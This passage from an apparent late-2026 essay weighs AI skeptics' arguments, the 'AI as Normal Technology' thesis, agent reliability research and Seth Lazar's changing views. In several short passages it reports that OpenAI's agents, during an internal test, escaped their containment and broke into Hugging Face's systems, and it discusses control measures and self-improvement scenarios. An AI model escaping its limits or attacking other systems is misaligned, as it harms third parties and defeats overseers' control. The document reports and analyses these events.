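Some of the testing ethics researchers had asked for took place. The persuasion studies supported by the AI Security Institute tested AI on tens of thousands of people, so they clearly belong to the human interaction layer. The Stanford payroll study belongs to the systemic layer, though economists rather than AI companies carried it out. Governments also gave tests more legal weight. Carro and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several important provisions, and they describe the EU as the first to require evaluations of general-purpose AI. The weaknesses Bean and colleagues found are therefore more serious, because a poor benchmark could now affect whether a company has met a legal duty.

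Companies still disclosed little about their agents. Most products in the AI Agent Index had at most a safety report on the underlying model, which covers roughly the capability layer alone. Measuring how reliably agents do their work became a separate research subject.

Outside researchers still got access mostly by invitation. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside investigators examine its records. They saw more than most researchers had ever been offered, but their access was brief and limited. A safe harbor like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed would not have helped them, because it covers publicly released products, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a private test.

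## Who still doubts the capability claims, and on what grounds?

Better tests and freer access for outsiders would settle some doubts about frontier models, but not those of people who think no test score can show understanding. The best-known skeptics in AI ethics were still making their case in late 2026, and only part of that case concerned what the systems can do.

### No mind behind the text

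Emily Bender and Alex Hanna dispute the industry's claims in their book *The AI Con* and on their podcast. In both they call a language model a "synthetic text extruding machine", which models how bits of words occur together and produces more text of the same kind. Many people credit Bender with saying that AI is a stochastic parrot, but she writes in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* that she never said this and never will, because she rejects "AI" as a description of any technology.

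In El Español's November 7 interview, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender repeated her 2021 argument that readers imagine a mind where there is none. She added that companies deliberately strengthen the illusion. Their chatbots write "I" although the system contains no self, and show the moving dots that a phone displays while a friend is typing.

Emily Bender's argument depends on a definition she published with Alexander Koller in 2020, in which understanding is a mapping from language to something outside language. A system could lack that mapping and still pass any test it can learn to pass from text alone. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an online essay, distinguishes several versions of the argument. According to one, models do not reason even if nobody can tell their output from reasoning, so no test of output could count against that version.

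Bender has also made claims that test results might contradict. Bender (2024) wrote that "what's not in the training data can't be 'learned' by the model," and she told TIME that anyone who expects otherwise is "expecting magic". She told El Español that when companies say a machine can do people's jobs or write literature, people should be able to answer that it isn't true.

### Unreliable products

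Timnit Gebru received a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her work on the harms and hype of AI. In an October 1 interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she said that technology executives market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". Raji and colleagues made the same complaint about AI products in general four years earlier.

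Bender would rather check a local shop's hours on its own website than rely on Google's AI summary, because the summary is sometimes wrong. She wants software that leads people to sources and helps them see who wrote what, and why. Better accuracy would remove most of her reason for checking the shop's website, but it would matter less in politics, where readers need to know whose opinion they are reading even if the summary reports it correctly.

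Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, apply similar doubts to the workplace. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact, also co-wrote the 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents. Travis LaCroix is a philosopher at Durham University. They say that nobody has quantified how much working time AI saves, and cite studies in which workers reported longer hours while managers believed productivity had risen. They also cite a study in which 56% of companies that announced job cuts saw their share prices fall over the following months. This is weak evidence about AI, because 56% is close to half and share prices fall for many reasons.

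### A word for many things

Most of Luccioni and LaCroix's paper is about the word "AI". They say it doesn't refer to a single class of objects, since people use it for methods, products, research programs and imaginary future machines. People also disagree about what counts as AI, and the systems called AI may have no common nature.

Using the word "AI" for both small predictive programs and large language models can let people cite the benefits of the small programs to justify the energy use of the large models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that the world would use much more fossil fuel for several years, but that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix answer that the programs most useful for climate modelling or for monitoring wildlife are mostly small predictive ones. Large language models, which need far more energy, are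 driving the construction of data centers.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about military systems, though they don't doubt that these systems can be useful. They want researchers and officials to name the system they mean, because an objection to one may not apply to others. Software that identifies faces, for example, raises different problems from software that plans deliveries or steers a swarm of drones.

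Blili-Hamelin and others make the related argument in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, is so contested that it makes good research goals harder to choose. Someone could accept this and still think current models are excellent programmers.

Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they conclude that policy meant to govern "AI" will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". Their own paper contains a counterexample. The European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and Luccioni and LaCroix report that OpenAI and Anthropic began watermarking text as a result. They fairly object that the two companies let only approved organizations use the detection tools. But a law can partly work even if its central term is vague, especially when each of its rules sets a specific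 duty.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

Bender told El Español that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both say all-powerful machines are inevitable and close, which is a reason to buy the product soon. Gebru made a similar argument on a podcast, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 if climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. She now hears in such warnings a coded message that the right people will bring utopia if they control the machine and anyone else will bring an apocalypse.

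Luccioni and LaCroix describe the fear of AI as a moral panic. In Stanley Cohen's 1972 account of moral panics, the press exaggerates a minor incident, authorities condemn some group as a threat to society, and the controls they introduce outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI is unusual because the people selling the technology lead it. Like Dekeyser, they think the sellers' warnings advertise the product's power.

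A claim can be true even when the people making it benefit from it, and many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention open letters that thousands of researchers and policymakers signed. Gebru's account of the companies' motives is also hard to test. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had amplified the rhetoric because they were about to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using the same rhetoric as an excuse not to. If her explanation fits both selling and not selling, neither is strong evidence for it.

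Her charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, is more specific. Gebru said that AI executives were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing law. Two days earlier, several of them had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, which fits her description. Luccioni and LaCroix describe a different route to capture, in which strict licensing and costly compliance shut out smaller competitors. They add that this depends on how lawmakers design the rules. Without that qualification, both weak and strict regulation would count as capture, and no policy could disprove the charge.

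Gebru also objects to treating AI mainly as a national security issue. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that she worries this removes decisions from public debate and draws attention away from discrimination and concentrated power. Luccioni and LaCroix likewise apply the 2023 distraction argument to energy, labor and ownership. Yet they report that opposition to data centers became one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 American elections, when warnings of catastrophe were widespread. The warnings may still have influenced what legislators did, but they did not stop the public from objecting to the industry's material harms.

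| Claim | Does it predict how well systems will perform? | Would it stand if they became much more capable? |
|---|---|---|
| Models do not understand language | Not by itself | Yes, on Bender's definition, for a system trained only on text |
| Products are unreliable | Yes | Only for products that still fail |
| "AI" and "AGI" name no single thing | No | Yes |
| Talk of superintelligence serves the companies | No, unless it includes the claim that such systems are impossible | Yes, but the warnings might then also be true |

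### A test from mathematics

In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that current models were at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto writes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this estimate was obsolete four months later. On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős.

The problem is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. With four points, the corners of a square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős asked how the maximum number of pairs grows with *n*. He conjectured that it is only slightly more than *n*, with the number of pairs per point growing more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs per point grows at least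 as fast as some fixed positive power of *n*.

Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The proof was innovative and used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, although human mathematicians improved substantially on the result within weeks. Outsiders could not use the model, but mathematicians could check the proof without having to trust OpenAI.

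It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the model. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, a post on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, says that professional mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote the important parts as a shorter proof. The mathematicians did real work, but the idea came from the model. Erdős problems may also suit AI unusually well, and mathematicians are now investigating whether they do.

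Nobody had known of a counterexample, so the training data could not have contained one. If Bender's remark about training data means that a model can't produce correct mathematics that nobody has written down, the result refutes it. But in her 2024 text, the remark comes directly after the statement that models are trained on form and have no access to meaning. On that reading, it means only that a model can't learn the connection between words and the world from words alone, which a proof about points on a plane does not test. Her broader comment to TIME is harder to defend.

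Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes "intellectual whiplash" over whether AI models reason. Researchers had published credible criticism of the idea, and then a model solved a famous open problem. The solution shows that the model's process can produce a sound argument, but it doesn't settle whether that process counts as reasoning.

Searches found no reply by Bender, Hanna or Gebru to the Erdős result, though they may have answered in a podcast or on social media. Bender's interview with El Español, more than five months after the announcement, does not mention mathematics. Luccioni and LaCroix don't discuss the result either.

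### Software and security

On software, Luccioni and LaCroix cite a trial by METR in which experienced open-source programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer. The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much a tool helps them, but poor evidence about programming in late 2026 because the tools dated from early 2025. Luccioni and LaCroix don't mention this in their discussion. METR later found that models could complete much longer tasks, though this doesn't show how much time a programmer saves. Luccioni and LaCroix accept that coding assistants can make some professional tasks more efficient, but they object to treating this as proof that "AI" in general improves work.

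Some of the best evidence in security comes from people who receive unsolicited AI output. Volunteers who maintain free software had complained about worthless bug reports written by AI. In March 2026, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, said that this had changed within about a month. "Now we have real reports," he said in an article listed in *Claude Mythos* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026). He added that other open-source projects had seen the same change. He wasn't selling the models that wrote the reports, though his remark doesn't include how many of them were correct.

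The security researcher Bruce Schneier was skeptical of the excitement over Anthropic's Claude Mythos, saying in The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that the evidence did not yet show a large advance and that many smaller models were just as capable. His argument counts against Anthropic's marketing, but it doesn't support the view that AI is useless for hacking, since it implies that the same ability is more widely available.

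Luccioni and LaCroix blame the break-in at Hugging Face on OpenAI's security failures, as Dignum had. They call it a hacking incident in their main text, but in a footnote they say only that agents "accessed the Internet" to examine datasets, without mentioning that the agents broke into another company's systems.

### What supports the skeptics

Unreliable AI products are easy to find in 2026, and they can do serious harm. OpenAI withdrew its own tool for detecting AI-written text because it was so often wrong. Other detectors remain in use even though early studies found them biased against non-native speakers. Luccioni and LaCroix report that authors have lost book deals and jobs over suspicions that they used AI, and that Black and other nonwhite authors have been disproportionately affected. Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled, and a German court ruled in 2026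 that operators are liable for false information their chatbots make up.

The skeptics also have good reason to distrust companies' self-reported figures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave entrants a week to have AI solve ten research-level questions. The rules forbade mathematical help from people, but OpenAI said its models had worked with "expert feedback", and several other entries seem to have come from long dialogues with human users. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped organize the challenge, asked how anyone could then judge how much was human and how much was AI.

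In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, while working with Claude. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, nobody had verified the proof when Meta's chief AI officer warned that "superintelligence is arriving", which the article took to be a response. Members of Congress then called for urgent limits. The proof may still turn out to be correct, but the skeptics describe just this sequence, in which one company's unchecked claim prompts a warning from another.

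Benchmarks have been unreliable too. FrontierMath contained errors, and one model got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. These problems are reasons to discount a particular score, but they don't affect the Erdős proof or the bug reports, which outsiders could check.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, gives a user's view that fits both sets of evidence. He uses language models to find references, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs, and finds them useful but says they need considerable supervision. When a model offers a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the mistake, then reads the argument critically himself. He does not treat agreement among the models as conclusive. He is also extremely concerned about AI's environmental, economic and political effects, and says his enthusiasm for the tools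 does not mean he approves of them.

### The charge of denial

Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology, has called denial the first stage of grief about AI. People who have borrowed the phrase argue that early denial delayed the debate over who should control these tools. The Nation's article on "AI risk deniers" similarly accused people of denying AI's dangers, rather than its abilities, and relied on a remark Bender made in 2023.

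Critics of Bender usually begin with the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper. *polly wants a better argument* contends that if the paper's definition of a language model covers only systems trained to predict text, its argument no longer applies to frontier models, and anyone who applies it to them has gone beyond its premises. This is a serious problem for the argument about meaning, because frontier models' training data includes images, which are outside language. It doesn't show that Bender denies any particular achievement, and she disowns the statement critics often attribute to her, that AI is a stochastic parrot.

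Hanna and Bender have shown plenty of contempt for people who warn about powerful AI. The notes to their May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) describe Senator Bernie Sanders's "descent into doomerism". The notes to the November episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2026) refer to "'AI safety' grifters" and list Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* among the texts discussed. Calling people grifters is an accusation about their motives and doesn't address whether what Anthropic reported about its models is true.

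Gebru told Duran that she had been telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". She was denying the existence of superintelligence, which no company has demonstrated, and a model can prove theorems without being superintelligent. Her phrase "faulty, unreliable systems" is a claim about ability, but a model can solve a hard problem and still get simple facts wrong. Using the phrase to dismiss a result that others had checked would be denial, but the published quotations don't show her doing so.

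Bender recently advised people to answer "it isn't true" when a company says that a machine can do someone's job. That answer rejects the claim about performance whatever the job or machine. She may well be right about most whole occupations, but a translator or a junior programmer would need to look at the evidence before using that answer.

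## Can one accept the capabilities and still reject the forecast of superintelligence?

Unlike Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable than it is now, but they reject the forecast of superintelligence, a system that surpasses people at nearly everything and that people may be unable to control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it.

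### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and diffusion follows as their use spreads through society. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up diffusion, which may depend on new work routines, organizations and laws.

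Electricity is their main example. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power and left everything else in place. The large gains took about 40 years because owners had to rebuild factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow diffusion further. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors noticing the illness first. Development is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe.

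People can adopt a technology quickly without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old, but the difference between trying a product and relying on it still matters when companies announce user numbers.

### Capability and power

Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change its surroundings. A program may understand banking perfectly, but it can't move money if the bank only lets it read accounts. People who forecast superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to align its goals with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power.

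Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human ability depends more on tools than on biology. Modern people would seem superintelligent to their distant ancestors, although human brains have changed little. They therefore think AI systems working alone should be compared with people who use AI. They predict that few real tasks will resemble chess, where a person can hardly improve on the machine's move. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

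The persuasion experiments are some evidence against the second prediction, since Claude outdid professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to a similar test in advance, because people often give to charity willingly. Their objection is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to test, since no ethics board would let an AI try to persuade volunteers to do something ruinous. The prediction is also hard to disprove because it compares AI with people who use AI. Those people perform better as AI improves, so the prediction fails only when they contribute almost nothing themselves.

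### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control often focus too narrowly on alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the model, or on having a person approve every action. Companies can also audit a system before release, monitor it in use, give it only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it at a fixed limit. In the café example, a payment card capped at $300 would have blocked the $2,900 order regardless of the model's output.

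Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters, secure browsers and trained staff are better defenses than the model itself. These defenses are part of a policy of resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from events nobody can predict. The alternative is nonproliferation, which restricts powerful AI to a few organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to enforce and dangerous, because many products would then share the same weaknesses. They admit that the choice is a dilemma, because open models spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but nobody could recall them if a superintelligence became a threat.

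In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard." The break-in at Hugging Face makes this difficult to accept, because OpenAI's agents escaped the limits meant to contain them. Better engineering might have prevented this, but several organizations had similar trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any deployment.

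This weakens the safety argument more than the economic one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a person can accept either argument without the other, and their later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* reports that many readers accept only the economic one. The paper warns that governments which don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

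### Right nine times out of ten

The two expect slow diffusion partly because an agent may be able to do a task without doing it reliably. In the 2024 paper "AI Agents That Matter", Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticized agent benchmarks for focusing on accuracy and neglecting cost. In "Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability" (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues studied reliability, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure can kill. They tested 15 models released over about two years by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on general research tasks (the GAIA benchmark) and simulated airline customer service (τ-bench).

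| Dimension | Question | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent succeed or fail at the same tasks each time? | Run each task five times | Low for all models; small models were often as consistent as large ones |
| Robustness | Can it cope with small changes? | Reword instructions, change data formats, make tools fail | Most coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still hurt many |
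| Predictability | Can it tell when it has failed? | Ask for its confidence after each task | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA models got little better at spotting their own failures |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have another model check the record | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in customer service |

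The consistency measure shows how reliability differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an employer who knows that an agent always fails at a task can give the task to someone else.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Accuracy rose sharply over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on GAIA. Narayanan later put the improvement at five or ten percentage points.

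The comparison between the two trends is rough. Two of the three robustness measures, together two-ninths of the overall score, had little room to rise because most models were already close to the maximum. The consistency score can fall as an agent improves, dropping from 1 to 0 when an agent goes from never succeeding to succeeding half the time. The separate results are therefore more informative than the overall score, but they come from only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and from models older than GPT-6 Astra.

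Small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. Suppose an agent arranges business trips in ten steps, such as finding a flight, checking the budget and booking a hotel, and gets each step right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of a trip with no mistakes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To get 90% of trips entirely right, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

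Real mistakes may not be independent. A hundred trips involve 1,000 steps and, on average, 100 mistakes. If those mistakes all fell on the same ten trips, the other 90 would go right, but if every trip had exactly one, none would. The same accuracy per step could therefore mean that anywhere from 0% to 90% of trips go right, so an employer would want to know how the mistakes are likely to be distributed.

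If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a person who catches nine out of ten of its mistakes raises the accuracy of each step to 99%. This is why Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own. But the person has to check carefully, and the programmers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often took shortcuts.

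One could reply that capable models will eventually become reliable too. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

### What would prove them wrong?

No benchmark score could refute Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities improve quickly. In their guide, they told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be a poor reason to disagree. The thesis would be seriously weakened if hospitals, courts and banks rapidly handed important decisions to AI, or if AI clearly beat trained forecasters who had good tools.

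But Narayanan and Kapoor also call their central claim "almost tautological" and say it concerns how technology and society affect each other rather than any particular outcome. The claim is partly advice, too, so if companies gave up control of AI, the two could say that people had ignored it. These defenses make the thesis hard to refute, and evidence that merely fits it should count for less.

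Narayanan gave a clearer condition in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He said the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same. The 2025 guide had conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if this happened.

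Narayanan takes the possibility of AI self-improvement seriously but says he isn't very worried about it. A company that announces self-improvement might mean only that a model tests small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work. He argues that replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers would be far harder, because AI improves most easily where a computer can check the result, as with speed, and nobody has a good test for creativity. He allows for a few exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős problems.

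He also argues that self-improvement would not automatically produce humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. A brilliant machine could design a cancer drug, but the trials might still take 10 to 15 years. No machine could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow too fast.

These external limits are real, but they may slow AI's benefits much more than some of its harms. Drug trials delay new treatments, for example, while an agent can attack computers without a trial, a license or the victim's cooperation. OpenAI's agents organized their attack within days.

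Narayanan says that an agent can't yet be general-purpose, work without supervision, and handle high-stakes tasks all at once, though it can combine any two of these. He concludes that AI is still mainly a tool for collaboration. That conclusion fits the payroll records of experienced workers better than those of young workers.

### Software, electricity and the word "normal"

One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, without laying cables. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who have access to a model don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later.

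The first example also supports the other side. GPT-5 began choosing automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. The new default increased use more than a year of availability had. They rightly treat this as a success of product design, but it also shows that a company can sometimes change its users' behavior without waiting for them to learn anything, although it can't reorganize a hospital that way.

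Agents might also speed up their own diffusion. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an agent may be able to connect old databases, write training material or rebuild a company's software. Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer is that AI often can't remove what slows a job down most, such as regulation or unwritten knowledge. This answer is plausible for law and medicine but weaker for small software firms, which have fewer rules to satisfy and can start from scratch.

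Many readers took the "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* to mean ordinary or harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they kept "normal" to set their view against the belief that AI is an exception to history. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, expects the label to produce "constructive misinterpretation" and adds that the argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain its popularity, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

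### The exchange with the authors of AI 2027

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, replied to them in the project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that control is enough without alignment. He also objects to giving low priority to risks because they are speculative or not yet close.

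Alexander argues that evolution never selected people for predicting elections, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he has missed their point about tools, since better polls and software improve human forecasts too. They think forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from enormous amounts of calculation, so a trained team with simple software can forecast nearly as well as possible. A long enough contest between such teams and AI systems could test this claim.

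Alexander was also surprised that they had said so little about recursive self-improvement, which is central to his forecast. They replied that obstacles outside the laboratory would remain however well a system redesigned itself. When the *AI 2027* authors asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. The absence of widespread job losses by late 2026 supported their position, though the break-ins did not.

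Kapoor and Narayanan debated several of the *AI 2027* authors, and in September 2025 they announced that the two groups were preparing a joint statement of what they agreed on, organized by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They considered agreement on policy more important than agreement about the future. Their essay had listed measures that should help whichever forecast is right, including incident reports, early-warning systems, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues' safe harbor is one such measure, which a company could adopt without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

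## Who changed position, and what exactly changed?

Kapoor and Narayanan could work on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team without changing their minds about superintelligence, so new collaborators are weak evidence of a new opinion. To show that someone has changed position, we need two conflicting, dated statements by that person on the same question. This test will miss people who changed their minds privately, but without it a new research topic can be mistaken for a change of position.

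People can change their minds about what AI systems can do (capability), which problems deserve attention first (priorities), or whom they are willing to work with (allies). Someone might decide that coding agents work well and still think wage theft is more urgent than runaway machines.

### Seth Lazar, 2023 to 2025

The fullest case of a changed position is Seth Lazar, the philosopher at the Australian National University who helped propose agent advocates. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (May 2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied to the one-sentence statement on extinction. They were not convinced that preventing extinction was a global priority. They argued that a person using AI would probably cause any given disaster long before a rogue AI could, and that the executives who signed the statement were best placed to gain power from the technology. They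 accepted that extreme risks should be discussed, but said that harms already under way "should be our priority". They wanted researchers to study existing systems, "their immediate successors", and the institutions around them.

In April 2025, Lazar defended the study of future systems in his essay "Anticipatory AI Ethics". Anticipatory ethics means identifying a technology's ethical problems early enough to influence its design. He first discussed two kinds of objection to this approach.

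The moral objections are that scholars who discuss powerful future AI repeat claims that companies make and profit from, and that they distract from present harms. Some scholars predict catastrophe to avoid sounding like salespeople, which leaves them with little to offer if AI transforms society without killing everyone.

The epistemic objections are that people predict social change badly and often assume a technology's properties alone determine its effects. Early critics of the internet, for instance, expected people to be trapped in echo chambers, but the results were more complicated. Lazar thinks much of the theory of extinction risk makes the same mistake, because it treats a superintelligence's behavior as knowable without considering the society around it.

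His solution is for scholars to make conditional claims about what dangers and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems gained certain abilities while institutions stayed much as they are. One such claim is that agents would tend to strengthen the dominant platforms unless laws or better products prevented it.

Lazar calls the limit of such reasoning the "technological horizon". The possible worlds within it are those that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. He gives four conditions under which anticipatory ethics is especially worthwhile.

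| Condition | Lazar's case that AI meets it |
|---|---|
| The technology is improving fast | Models that mastered one game gave way to models that work in many fields |
| Discoveries might reach the whole society quickly | This is disputed, but companies can update software that billions of people already use |
| The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad | AI might greatly speed up economic growth, or make computer networks impossible to secure |
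| People can influence the outcome in advance | Designers can shape how the systems themselves behave |

Lazar recognizes that the condition about speed is the weakest, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow. He points out that by 2010, research on predicting clicks could go from a conference to Facebook's 700 million users within months. But Facebook was only changing its own software.

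Lazar also argues that anticipatory ethics has already succeeded. He says discriminatory algorithms have done less damage than the research literature might have led people to fear, because researchers warned about them early. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure the damage or the effect of the warnings. The original fears may also have been excessive, or much of the harm may have gone unrecorded.

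### Why reasoning models mattered to him

Lazar thought there had once been two arguments that language models had a built-in limit. A model spent the same amount of computation on every token (a word or part of a word), however important the token was. It also had to build on whatever it had already written, even if that led to a dead end. If someone asked whether 3,599 is a prime number and the model began with the wrong answer, "yes", it would tend to go on defending it.

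A reasoning model can try several approaches before responding, notice that 59 × 61 = 3,599, and answer that 3,599 is not prime. Lazar concluded that such models largely overcame both limits, and that it was now "hard to confidently place any upper bound" on what current methods could achieve. He did not expect unlimited gains, however, and mentioned a remaining obstacle, the gap between an impressive demonstration and a reliable product.

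He therefore saw a real chance that, within ten years, companies would use designs similar to today's to build transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society. Scholars could start by examining what the companies say they want. A laboratory that promises a "safe" superintelligence, for example, should be able to explain how voters would control it. Scholars could also look for assumptions that would no longer hold. Political philosophers usually assume that people are roughly equal and depend on one another, but this may not be true of software that can copy itself or merge with other software.

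The clearest change from 2023 is in Lazar's priorities. He now wrote that the direct risks from future systems might be morally more serious than those from current ones, and that it was irrational to dismiss this possibility out of hand. He also rejected the claim that attention to future risks necessarily takes attention away from present harms.

These two texts provide weaker evidence that his view of AI capability changed. In 2023, he and his coauthors said most signatories probably expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They based an argument on that expectation but attributed it to the signatories. Runaway AI also differs from transformative AI.

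His rule for choosing what to study hardly changed. His 2023 phrase "immediate successors" means much the same as his 2025 phrase "plausible extensions", but by 2025 he had come to think that those successors could be far more powerful.

There is no documented change in whom he was willing to work with either. In November 2023 he co-organized a meeting between AI safety researchers and fairness and accountability researchers, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes. Earlier that year he and Alondra Nelson had argued for a sociotechnical approach to safety. Searches found no earlier statement in which he refused to work with safety researchers.

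### Advice to philosophers, 2026

Lazar's view of what AI could do changed more clearly in early 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates*, a newsletter from his research group, MINT Lab, he told people who write about AI but had never used a coding agent that they "really (really) need to get started". His own early projects, begun the previous September, were promising but often stalled. Newer models largely solved the problems he had with long tasks and with coordination between agents. His group was now using agents to collect news and search more than 1,500 papers.

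In April 2025, Lazar said that agents might stall for years, do almost anything a competent person can do on a computer, or far surpass people, and that one could make a case for almost any set of probabilities for these outcomes. In 2026, he wrote that agents able to do a significant share of people's computer work were "now feasible", and that only deployment and diffusion still took time. The later statement addresses nearly the same question and is much more definite.

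Lazar emphasizes continuity, saying he had argued since a talk in February 2023 that capable agents were coming. This is a recollection, and its dates conflict, because he places the talk at the release of GPT-4, which came out in March. His account is still compatible with the change in his position, since he could have expected such agents and been unsure how far they would progress.

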